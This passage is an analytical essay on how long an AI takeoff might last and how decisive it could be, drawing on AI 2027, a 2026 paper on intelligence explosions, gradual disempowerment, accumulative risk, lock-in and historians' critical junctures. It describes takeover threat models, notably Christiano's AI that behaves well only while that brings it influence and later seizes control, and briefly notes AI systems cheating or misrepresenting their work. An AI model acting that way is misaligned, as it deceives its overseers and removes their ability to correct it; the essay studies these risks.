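The speed-ups are guesses too. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. If saved coding time were the only benefit, coding would have to take up 81% of research time today, which seems too high. But they also expect faster coding to let a company choose its projects more flexibly. If the first speed-up were 2 instead of 5, the first step in the table would lengthen only from about five months to about nine, because the speed-up would still reach 25 by the end of the step.

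That figure of 25 comes largely from a survey of AI researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the scenario's team asked them how much faster their work would go with many AI assistants but no extra computing power, and most answered "somewhat faster". The forecast then compounds many such gains into a takeoff of about a year. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, combined four forecasts of the first step and got a median of 0.55 years, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

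### Why the later models are slower

In December 2025, the group replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which measures the transition from the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. What happens next depends mainly on whether AI's research taste, including its choice of experiments, improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

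In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. At the new model's median settings, each would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if better taste were the only source of improvement. With a ratio of 0.7, ten doublings take about three times as long as the first one, compared with 26 times as long with a ratio of 1.2. The old ratio came from the forecasters' guess about the first step. The new one has a better basis because it draws on records of how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on various measures.

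Takeoffs in the new model are faster than the ratio of 1.2 implies because other things also drive progress, especially growing supplies of computing power. With Lifland's settings, AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence within one year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. He then raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. His median is therefore between one and three years, and he sees a substantial chance of a takeoff as short as the one in *AI 2027*.

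In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, 38 months apart. He attributes the delay to physical limits such as power shortages and slow data centre construction. The AI Futures Project now expects computing power to grow more slowly, but says the takeoff is longer primarily because it changed how it estimates whether improvements in AI speed up further improvement.

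Subtracting one date from the other also hides that early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in the model. Among the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in the *AI 2027* forecast, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure this pattern is right, because if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated far more chips, which might make the takeoff extremely fast.

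The August 2026 update made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had previously left out the time needed to train a new model before software improvements take effect. Including this delay, which Ord considers central, made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays. He capped the length in some simulations, since AI that speeds up chip production would make takeoffs of more than five years unlikely. Although the update lengthened the expected takeoff, it moved the group's arrival dates slightly earlier.

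All of these figures assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out regulation and pauses, so the actual transition could take longer even if the model is right. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes one such pause at OpenAI, which has stopped training its most capable models.

### Surveys

Surveys of AI researchers seem to imply a much longer transition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, summarizes the large survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. In the previous year's survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

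Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. If so, the 69-year gap between the medians reflects how long AI takes to spread rather than to improve. But the AI Futures Project describes the second question as about when all occupations become fully *automatable*. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every occupation, so on that reading most of the gap comes from inconsistent answers. The wording of a question can move the median by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Answers also differ greatly depending on whether researchers give a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability. These medians are therefore poor evidence about the length of a takeoff.

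Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where the public predicts future events, have moved much further. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for its "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025. These estimates suggest a short gap between the two milestones, but neither milestone is superintelligence.

### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September 2026. The group, which includes OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They extrapolate how soon AI could do long research projects and estimate how quickly progress could accelerate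 after AI has taken over all the research, but they don't give a date for an intelligence explosion or a probability that one will happen.

The forecast that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028 is based on METR's time horizon continuing to double about every three months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, so at that pace the horizon would reach about 7,700 hours by June 2028, or nearly four years of full-time work. Doubling every four months would give about 1,500 hours, or nine months of work, so the forecast would still hold after a moderate slowdown. It would fail at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, which would give only 192 hours, or about five weeks. Even if the horizon becomes long enough, a company might not hand over a project to AI with a 50% chance of success.

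Chan and colleagues also collect direct evidence that AI is taking over research. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI systems have beaten human experts on a problem in AI safety, and in some situations they are better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. One automated pipeline generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, although workshops can be less strict than the main conference. But GPT-6 fails at some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. The evidence for rapid automation of well-defined work is stronger than the evidence for full automation. Chan and colleagues say only that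 people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years.

The second part of the forecast is a tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues think a shortage of data could hold this back, in addition to limits on computing power and training time. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. AI can get round this in coding and mathematics by checking its own attempts, but in biology it may have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments.

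An uneven transition is quite likely. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. They consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, as Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

Chan and colleagues warn that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close", because progress would outpace ordinary policymaking, while legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. Defences may also speed up less than threats do. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. They also fear that companies could lose oversight of their own research, and that a modest lead could grow large enough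 to overwhelm the checks on a state or company.

Their model gives some idea of how short the warning could be. With the same inputs, progress reaches twice today's pace about nine and a half months after full automation, and ten times today's pace some seven and a half months later. Anthropic has told investors that it recognised a past acceleration only after it had happened. If a company took three months to notice that its pace had doubled, 40% of the remaining time would be gone. (The comparison is loose, because no company has fully automated its research.)

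Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare. They propose mandatory reports on how much research AI does and how fast it is improving, with auditors perhaps working inside AI companies. They also suggest developing ways to pause particular research workloads and making emergency plans for job losses, international conflict or loss of control. They mention a possible limit on how fast capabilities grow, which would directly lengthen the transition.

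### The record so far

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They considered the section on early 2026, which covered the automation of coding, very accurate. They considered the mid-2026 section less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, though they wondered whether they had chosen a bad survey to measure it.

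This is a good result for such a detailed scenario, especially since the forecasters didn't consider its pace the most likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but that his median had already moved to 2028 and other members of the team had later medians. It suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of what might happen. But the forecasters graded themselves, and the grades cover only the run-up, so they don't test the estimate that the takeoff would last about a year.

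The forecast arrival dates have been unstable. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mainly because the group had corrected its earlier model, which ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. By the time of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

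Others have moved in the same direction since METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He reports that Christiano, who made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano can still believe that progress is smooth, but a takeover that soon would almost certainly come before the four-year doubling of world output he predicted in 2018.

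Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has almost no resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration. Better record-keeping would help only partly, because the milestones are hard to observe. The AI Futures Project defines the automated coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. No company will run that experiment, so someone will have to judge when the milestone has been reached. Chan and colleagues also leave a precise test for an intelligence explosion to future work.

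Outsiders may not see the relevant systems at all. Of the 25 people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026), 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Even people who see the same evidence can disagree about what it means. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes how some observers see researchers' use of AI as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others think it is more like the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

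一色 had followed the technology behind ChatGPT for years, so he thought at first that people were making too much fuss about it. He soon realised that it had been a major turning point. He expects the same with superhuman AI, and doubts that any simulation can predict the month it will arrive.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance which concrete signs would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders could test for the first if companies released the models, but checking the second would require data that the companies hold and a decision about how to count research.

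## Can a fast change settle little, and a slow one much?

Even if we knew exactly how long the transition would take, we would not know how much it would settle. People might be able to reverse a fast change a year later, and they might lose the power to reverse a slow one before it ends. The table has an example of each combination.

| | Settles much | Settles little |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Within a year, one company's AI gains decades of progress. The company disables its rivals' computers and weapons, and nobody can stop it afterwards. | Within a year, one company's AI gains decades of progress. Rivals copy it within weeks, and governments still decide who may run it. |
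| Slow | Over 30 years, firms, media and ministries hand nearly all their work to AI, until nobody needs people's labour, taxes or consent. | Over 30 years, AI takes over many jobs. People move into new ones, and every new parliament can change the rules. |

The most familiar case is a slow change that settles little, at least for workers' bargaining power. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Electrification and the computer spread during that time, but employers still needed workers.

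### From four months to forty

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that a developer with a lead big enough to dominate the world (a decisive strategic advantage) might use it to form a single agency that makes the world's most important decisions (a singleton). Leading technology projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals. Bostrom argued that even such a short lead could become overwhelming in a fast takeoff.

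Suppose two developers are four months apart, and research at each becomes ten times as fast once its AI reaches a certain level. The table shows their progress from that level, in months of work at the ordinary pace.

| Months since the leader reached the level | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −3 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

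The follower always stays four months behind on the calendar, but its lag measured in ordinary progress grows to 40 months before leveling off. If research at both companies later becomes a hundred times as fast as the ordinary pace, the same four months will equal 400 months, or 33 years, of ordinary progress.

A 40-month lead need not be decisive. GPT-4 came out 35 months before Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon is about 180 times as long. A company that had Opus 4.6 while everyone else had GPT-4 could have made a fortune, but it could hardly have conquered the world. So the length of a lead matters less than what the leading system can do that the others can't prevent. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, claims that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. If so, a 40-month lead near that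 level would matter far more than the same lead between two chatbots.

### Why the leader might not win

A lead lasts only while the ideas behind it stay secret. In the example above, if the follower learns of each improvement one month after the leader makes it, the gap can't exceed ten months of ordinary progress. A thief who copies the finished model closes most of the gap in a day, but still needs the chips to run it.

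Rivals can also imitate without stealing. Christiano, in a reply to Bostrom's chapter, argued that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. Customers and competitors then learn what it can do. An AI company could keep its best model to itself, but it would give up revenue it may need for its next model.

Factories slow the leader down too. Suppose a new weapon normally takes three years to design and three years to produce in quantity, and AI makes only the design work ten times as fast. The leader then finishes in about 40 months, and its tenfold advantage in research gives it the weapon only four months before the follower. This reply doesn't apply to cyberattacks or persuasion, which need no new factories, and a superhuman AI might also find ways to speed up production.

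Finally, everyone else can combine against the leader. A company with 5% of the world's research resources that is ten times as productive as the others still does only about half as much research as the rest of the world. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Today's leading companies are much bigger, so they would need a smaller jump in productivity. A coalition would also have to notice the danger and agree on a response within a few months, which would be hard if even the leader recognises its acceleration only afterwards.

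These replies are reasons to think a decisive lead is less likely, but most of them rely on processes that take time. They are convincing if the takeoff lasts several years, but much less so if it lasts a few months and the leader keeps its progress secret.

### The lead that America did not use

The atomic bomb was an abrupt change that did not settle who would rule the world. AI Impacts found no larger jump in any of the trends it studied, and the United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, according to Astral Codex Ten, but the American government let its monopoly lapse, and the Cold War followed.

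A lead therefore settles the future only if its holder is willing to use it. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks superintelligence could be more tempting to use than the bomb, because it might allow a bloodless change of regime. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton. A country that expects its rival to get such a weapon next year may surrender, or attack while it still can, so talk of a decisive advantage could start a war even if nobody ever gains one.

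The comparison has limits, since it is doubtful whether the small American arsenal of 1947 could have forced the Soviet Union to submit. Whether a change is decisive also depends on which outcome is in question. The years from 1945 to 1949 largely decided that humanity would live with nuclear weapons, because nobody can uninvent them, but did not decide which country would dominate.

### Failure without an event

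In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that people could lose control of the future without any AI suddenly seizing it. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many methods and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her in the same way.

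Christiano imagines a whole society run on such measures. Police forces use AI to lower reported crime, eventually by suppressing complaints. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have an effect on the world. For a time people notice these problems and choose better measures. But as the system grows more complex, they need AI to choose the measures too, and this AI also pursues whatever is easy to measure. A country that slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily.

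People really do get richer for a while, so experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano doubts there will be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

The essay's second half describes a more violent ending. Training might produce AI that seeks influence for its own sake and behaves well only while that brings it more influence. This incentive disappears once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many failures at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then start a cascade of failures. Humans could also lose control quietly, with generals finding out only later, when the automated army ignores an order.

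Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, objected in the discussion under *What failure looks like* that Christiano's wording had misled some readers into thinking the story contained no robot armies seizing control. Christiano agreed that he had understated the end. He said that the period in which people lose their ability to steer might look brief to an onlooker, and suggested that it might be about a year before the robots took over. The failure he describes is therefore gradual in that it isn't a single event, but it need not be slow.

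Shulman also thought that halfway states would be unstable. If people have AI that mostly does what they want, they will use it to build better AI and to undo the earlier manipulation. If they can no longer do that, they will soon lose nearly everything. This is a serious objection to the idea that people will lose control gradually over a long period. It assumes, though, that people can agree on what needs fixing and act on it while competing with one another, and Christiano expects them to lose those abilities.

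### How people might become unnecessary

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well mainly because they could not function without them. Voting and consumer choice help, but the need for human work is the deeper protection. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, people lose this protection, and anyone who refuses to use AI loses to competitors who use it. This could happen even if no AI has hostile aims and every AI does what its owner asks.

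People influence what firms produce through their spending, and most of the money they spend comes from wages. Consumer spending is around 70% of US output. Suppose output grows by 10% a year for 30 years while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 6%. The economy becomes about 17 times as large, and workers' total pay rises by about 75%. This would not look like a collapse, but firms would have much less reason to produce what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

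Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer get what they need to live. If AI firms bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials tenfold over the same 30 years, that higher pay would buy only about 17% as much of them as before, even though entertainment might be almost free. Wages could also rise at first and then collapse before AI had taken over every task, so early prosperity would be little reassurance.

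Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas need people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI writes, chooses and passes on ideas, a harmful one could survive without healthy human followers. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could then make later models from other companies adopt the same character.

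Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Rulers also have to worry that soldiers and police will refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force would not refuse, and it could probably detect protests before they formed.

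Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another would move the problem without solving it. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people who once funded the government would live on its payments. The government would then have economic power over them just when they had the least power over it.

### Could people stop a slow decline?

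One objection is that people would have decades to notice, and could in principle vote to tax AI, limit it or ban it from certain jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and that countries which limited AI would lose ground to those that didn't. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, although they believe people can still intervene now.

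This answer explains why resistance would be difficult, but not why it would become impossible. People who have lost their jobs can still overthrow a government if its soldiers are human. Automating armies and police forces therefore seems to be the step that would make the decline hard to reverse, and it could happen long before or long after AI takes over most office work.

Another objection is that people could keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues mention a counterexample from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats owned a great deal at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Their history supports the prediction that owners who contribute little lose relative power. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so their history does little to show that such owners would also lose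 the means to live.

On AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, Christiano discussed why people could not reverse a gradual handover. He imagined people delegating nearly everything to 100 billion AI workers, about twelve for every person alive. People would then have no other way to get things done, and almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that didn't want the handover reversed. This argument assumes that the AI workers care whether the handover is reversed, which Kulveit and colleagues' account does not require.

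### Many small shocks

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. In the decisive version, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She considers this the conventional picture and quotes Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

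Her scenario is set in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals get into homes and power grids through cheap connected devices. Small laboratories use AI to design dangerous pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

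A simple calculation shows why the trigger of a collapse matters less than the damage that came before it. Suppose a healthy society collapses only after a shock so severe that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Its chance of collapse within a decade is about 1%. If damage from AI leaves it so fragile that a milder shock, with a 1 in 10 chance each year, is enough, its chance of collapse within a decade rises to 65%. Historians might date the collapse to a particular blackout or bank failure, but without that one, another shock would probably have caused it.

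Kasirzadeh's account therefore still includes a decisive event, but an ordinary one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes a gradual loss of control, caused by many agents and without a single defining event. Safety tests on individual models would miss most of this process, and the paper concludes that much of the effort to prevent it would have to go into how society adopts AI and whether people can meet their basic needs.

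The weakest point in the accumulative account is the claim that society could not recover. Many societies have collapsed, and people rebuilt or moved elsewhere. A global collapse would be worse because no unaffected region could help, but that would make recovery slower rather than impossible.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, assumes AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption seems a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh. Chip factories and data centres need reliable electricity, trade and some public order, so a collapsing society might stop improving its AI long before the final shock. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario the economy is booming, so progress could easily continue.

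### What makes a change permanent?

Under the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, listed in the forum post *What is lock in*, values are locked in if a singleton run by AGI holds them and they don't change over time. This definition fits Bostrom's story better than Kulveit and colleagues', in which no single agency is in charge.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) says that to last, an institution must preserve information about its aims, keep carrying them out, and prevent anyone from disrupting it. Dictatorships have usually failed at one of these because their rulers grew old and died, foreign powers intervened, or new technology and social change favoured people with different values.

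AI could help with all three. A computer can keep exact copies of a written aim in many places and check them against one another, so the aim need not change from one generation to the next. AI officials don't age, and a later copy can do the same job in the same way. If one institution governed the whole world, there would also be no foreign power to intervene.

AI could make a regime last far longer. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for 69 years and about 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving for a thousand. If AI cut the yearly risk to 1 in 100,000, the regime would have a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years. This calculation is the same whether the regime took power in a weekend or over half a century.

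Many people doubt that actions today can predictably affect the far future. They expect most effects to wash out over time, except extinction, which is permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that several developments people could see within their lifetimes might keep effects from washing out. His summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways. He is not very confident that these will happen.

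Immortal rulers would remove one of the main reasons regimes have changed, but their rivals might be immortal too. Settling space could fix who owns what in each region, but it could also make a global dictatorship harder to maintain, since distant colonies might break away. An institution with AI enforcement seems the clearest candidate for lock-in because it could deal with several sources of instability at once. Lock-in is not bad by definition, since a permanent and effective ban on slavery would be a form of it.

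The permanence Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require anyone to defend an aim. Every country might regret its dependence on AI and still be unable to be the first to give it up. This situation would probably be less durable than a regime that actively prevents change, because a treaty or a shared disaster could end it for everyone. But if people no longer controlled their armies or their food supply, they might not be able to make such a treaty.

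### One moment, several or none

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people may get no second attempt once an AI crosses one all-important threshold. Before that point, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. Steven Adler's review of the book contrasts this with early aviation, where colleagues could learn from a crash that killed a pilot, whereas a failed superintelligence might leave no one alive to learn from the failure.

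This argument assumes that AI has aims that conflict with people's and that nothing else is strong enough to stop it, but it doesn't require a jump. Better computer security or a second AI that people could trust would raise the level of ability an AI would need to take over. That level could also differ from place to place. Shulman imagined a future in which AI has taken over the United States and China, while Japan's AI and robot army are still under human control.

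There could also be several decisive moments, because the developments on MacAskill's list need not happen together. Governments might set up AI-enforced institutions decades before anyone settles another planet. The order would then matter a great deal, because an early decision could determine who makes all the later ones. If only a few people are left to make them, the later moments will be decisive only for those few. People will have further chances to change course if the early decision leaves power widely shared.

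There might be no decisive moment, even if the outcome is final. Suppose that in each of 30 years there is a 3% chance that society takes a step it can't reverse. No single year looks especially dangerous, but the chance that society takes such a step at some point in the 30 years is 60%. People might not agree afterward on which step it was.

Several decisive periods seem more likely than one. Everything would depend on a single moment only if one actor or AI gained a huge lead, kept everyone else from catching up, and used that lead to settle nearly every important question at once. That could happen in a very fast takeoff. In a slower one, countries would probably decide separately how far to automate their armies, who owns the most capable AI, and whether people can still switch it off. They could get some of these decisions right and others wrong.

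## How do historians identify a turning point?

Political scientists and historians use the term "critical juncture" for a short period in which choices are unusually likely to have lasting effects on institutions. The idea goes back at least to 1967, when Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the party systems of Western Europe to three "crucial junctures" in each country's history. Later writers applied it to subjects ranging from welfare policy to the causes of war, often without explaining what made a juncture critical. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, tried to define the term more strictly.

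### When choices matter more

An institution can be a single party, a public policy or a whole system of government. For most of its life it is stable or changes slowly, because people have built their plans around it and would lose by starting again. Researchers call this path dependence. Occasionally, the economic, cultural and organisational pressures that normally limit leaders become much weaker. Leaders then have more options, and their choices are more likely to affect how the institution develops. Capoccia and Kelemen consider contingency, the possibility that events could have gone differently, the defining feature of a critical juncture, so a dramatic period with only one possible outcome doesn't qualify.

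A juncture must also be short compared with the process it starts. A ten-year period could be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. Very long junctures are doubtful in any case, because the usual constraints tend to return if an upheaval drags on. Earlier researchers were less strict, and the junctures in one well-known study of Latin America lasted nine to 23 years.

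Anyone who calls a period critical has to name the outcome it was critical for. A period that transforms a country's party system may leave its form of government unchanged. So we can't say whether the 2020s are a turning point for AI without choosing an outcome, such as who owns the most capable models or whether people can still switch them off.

The choices that matter are usually those of powerful people. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and there is no rule about which side of the road to drive on. By chance, a few more drivers choose one side, others follow, and soon everyone drives there. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that much of Europe settled the question differently. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across the continent. Historians can look for a decisive choice in Europe, but on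 Arthur's island they would find only many minor ones.

### How critical was January 1933?

Capoccia and Kelemen's model case is Henry Turner's *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*, a history of the month before Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. Turner argued that by then Germany could no longer return to full democracy but could have ended up with a military regime instead of a Nazi one. The army could keep order, much of it was hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. Barely a dozen people made the decisions that mattered, and Turner concluded from the documents that they were free to decide otherwise.

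Capoccia and Kelemen measure how critical a juncture was in two ways. They ask how far it raised the probability of the outcome, giving more weight to outcomes that it made nearly certain. They also ask how long its effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. One formula combines the two:

score = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) / (1 − ln *P*₁) × ln(*T*₁ / *T*₀)

*P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₁ is its probability afterwards. *T*₀ is the length of the juncture, and *T*₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The natural logarithm, ln, prevents events from getting huge scores merely because they are very old.

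In the German case, *T*₀ is one month, and Capoccia and Kelemen compare it with the twelve years the Nazi regime lasted. They don't give probabilities, but if the chance of a consolidated Nazi regime rose from 20% to 80%, the first part of the formula would be 0.6/1.22, or 0.49, the second would be ln 144, or 4.97, and the score would be about 2.4. The table compares this with three invented cases.

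| Case | Change in probability | Length of juncture | Time to outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1933 | 20% to 80% | 1 month | 12 years | 2.4 |
| The same change, but slower | 20% to 80% | 3 years | 12 years | 0.7 |
| Early decision | 10% to 60% | 1 month | 5 years | 1.4 |
| Last-minute decision | 90% to 95% | 1 hour | 5 hours | 0.08 |

Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate such scores, and the numbers are too sensitive to the choice of dates to take literally. Dating the German juncture to a single day, with the same change in probability, raises its score from 2.4 to 4.1. The formula is more useful for working out whether two historians disagree about the odds, the dates or the outcome.

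The score also leaves out how much the outcome matters. A chess club that rewrote its rules in one evening and kept them for 50 years could easily score higher than January 1933.

Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish critical junctures from tipping points. At a tipping point, pressure built up over a long time crosses a threshold, and change comes quickly. Someone might have prevented the change just before the threshold, but its probability had been rising all along, so choices didn't suddenly start to matter more. The final collapse in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario is a tipping point in this sense.

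### Near misses

Capoccia and Kelemen's definition depends on what could have happened, so a critical juncture need not end in change. Suppose a democracy has a 90% chance of surviving before a crisis, a 40% chance at the worst point and a 95% chance afterwards. Comparing before and after shows a rise of only five points, which makes the crisis look unimportant, but the rise from the worst point is 55 points. This is why *P*₀ in the formula is the lowest probability rather than the probability before the crisis.

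Researchers who study only crises that ended in change can't easily tell which decisions made the difference. If ten democracies collapsed after their presidents ruled by emergency decree, researchers would need to check whether other democracies survived the same thing before blaming the decrees. Capoccia's earlier work on Europe between the world wars therefore included democracies where leaders' decisions helped prevent a breakdown. A history of AI would need the same kind of evidence, including incidents that people contained and models that companies nearly released.

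To show that a choice mattered, a historian has to argue about what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend rules to keep these counterfactuals realistic. The alternative should have been available at the time, and ideally the decision-makers considered and narrowly rejected it. The outcome should also follow the choice soon enough that other things would plausibly have stayed the same. The evidence is often surprisingly good, because official records can contain as much about the options people rejected as about the ones they chose.

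A counterfactual can make a famous event look less important. In 1963 and 1964, the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can rely on in national courts, and that it overrides conflicting national law. The European Union's legal system could not have developed as it did without these doctrines. But if the court had not established them then, it might well have done so a few years later, because it had a lasting interest in expanding European law and a steady supply of cases. The doctrines were also not accepted by all national courts and governments until 1979, which is slow for a turning point.

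Capoccia and Kelemen attach more importance to Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which allows national courts to ask the European court how to interpret European law. The court built up its power through the cases it received this way. The negotiators could easily have left the article out. They included it at the suggestion of a low-level German customs official, and the member states didn't foresee what it would do.

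The same reasoning applies to technical breakthroughs. If a company discovers a better way to train AI that three rivals would have found within months, the discovery may be essential to what follows, but its date isn't critical. An obscure clause in a contract or law could matter more.

### Does a turning point need a legacy?

In the *Introduction* to a book of essays on critical junctures, the political scientists Collier and Munck (2022) put more weight on what a juncture leaves behind. They describe critical junctures as large, rapid and discontinuous changes with an enduring legacy, meaning an effect that persists after its original cause has gone. An earlier article, *Introduction to Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (2017), similarly defines them as major episodes of institutional innovation that generate such a legacy. Researchers then have to find out how contingent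 each juncture was, since some leave a great deal to choice while others follow largely from what came before.

The two approaches classify some cases differently. Under Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, a democracy that barely survives a crisis has been through a critical juncture, but it has not if a juncture must be a major change. Article 177 fits their definition well, but it is hard to call a minor clause in a long treaty a large and rapid change.

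The criteria also differ in when people can apply them. People can confirm a legacy only in hindsight. During the events, they can sometimes tell that several options are open and that a few people will choose among them, but they still have to guess whether the effects will last.

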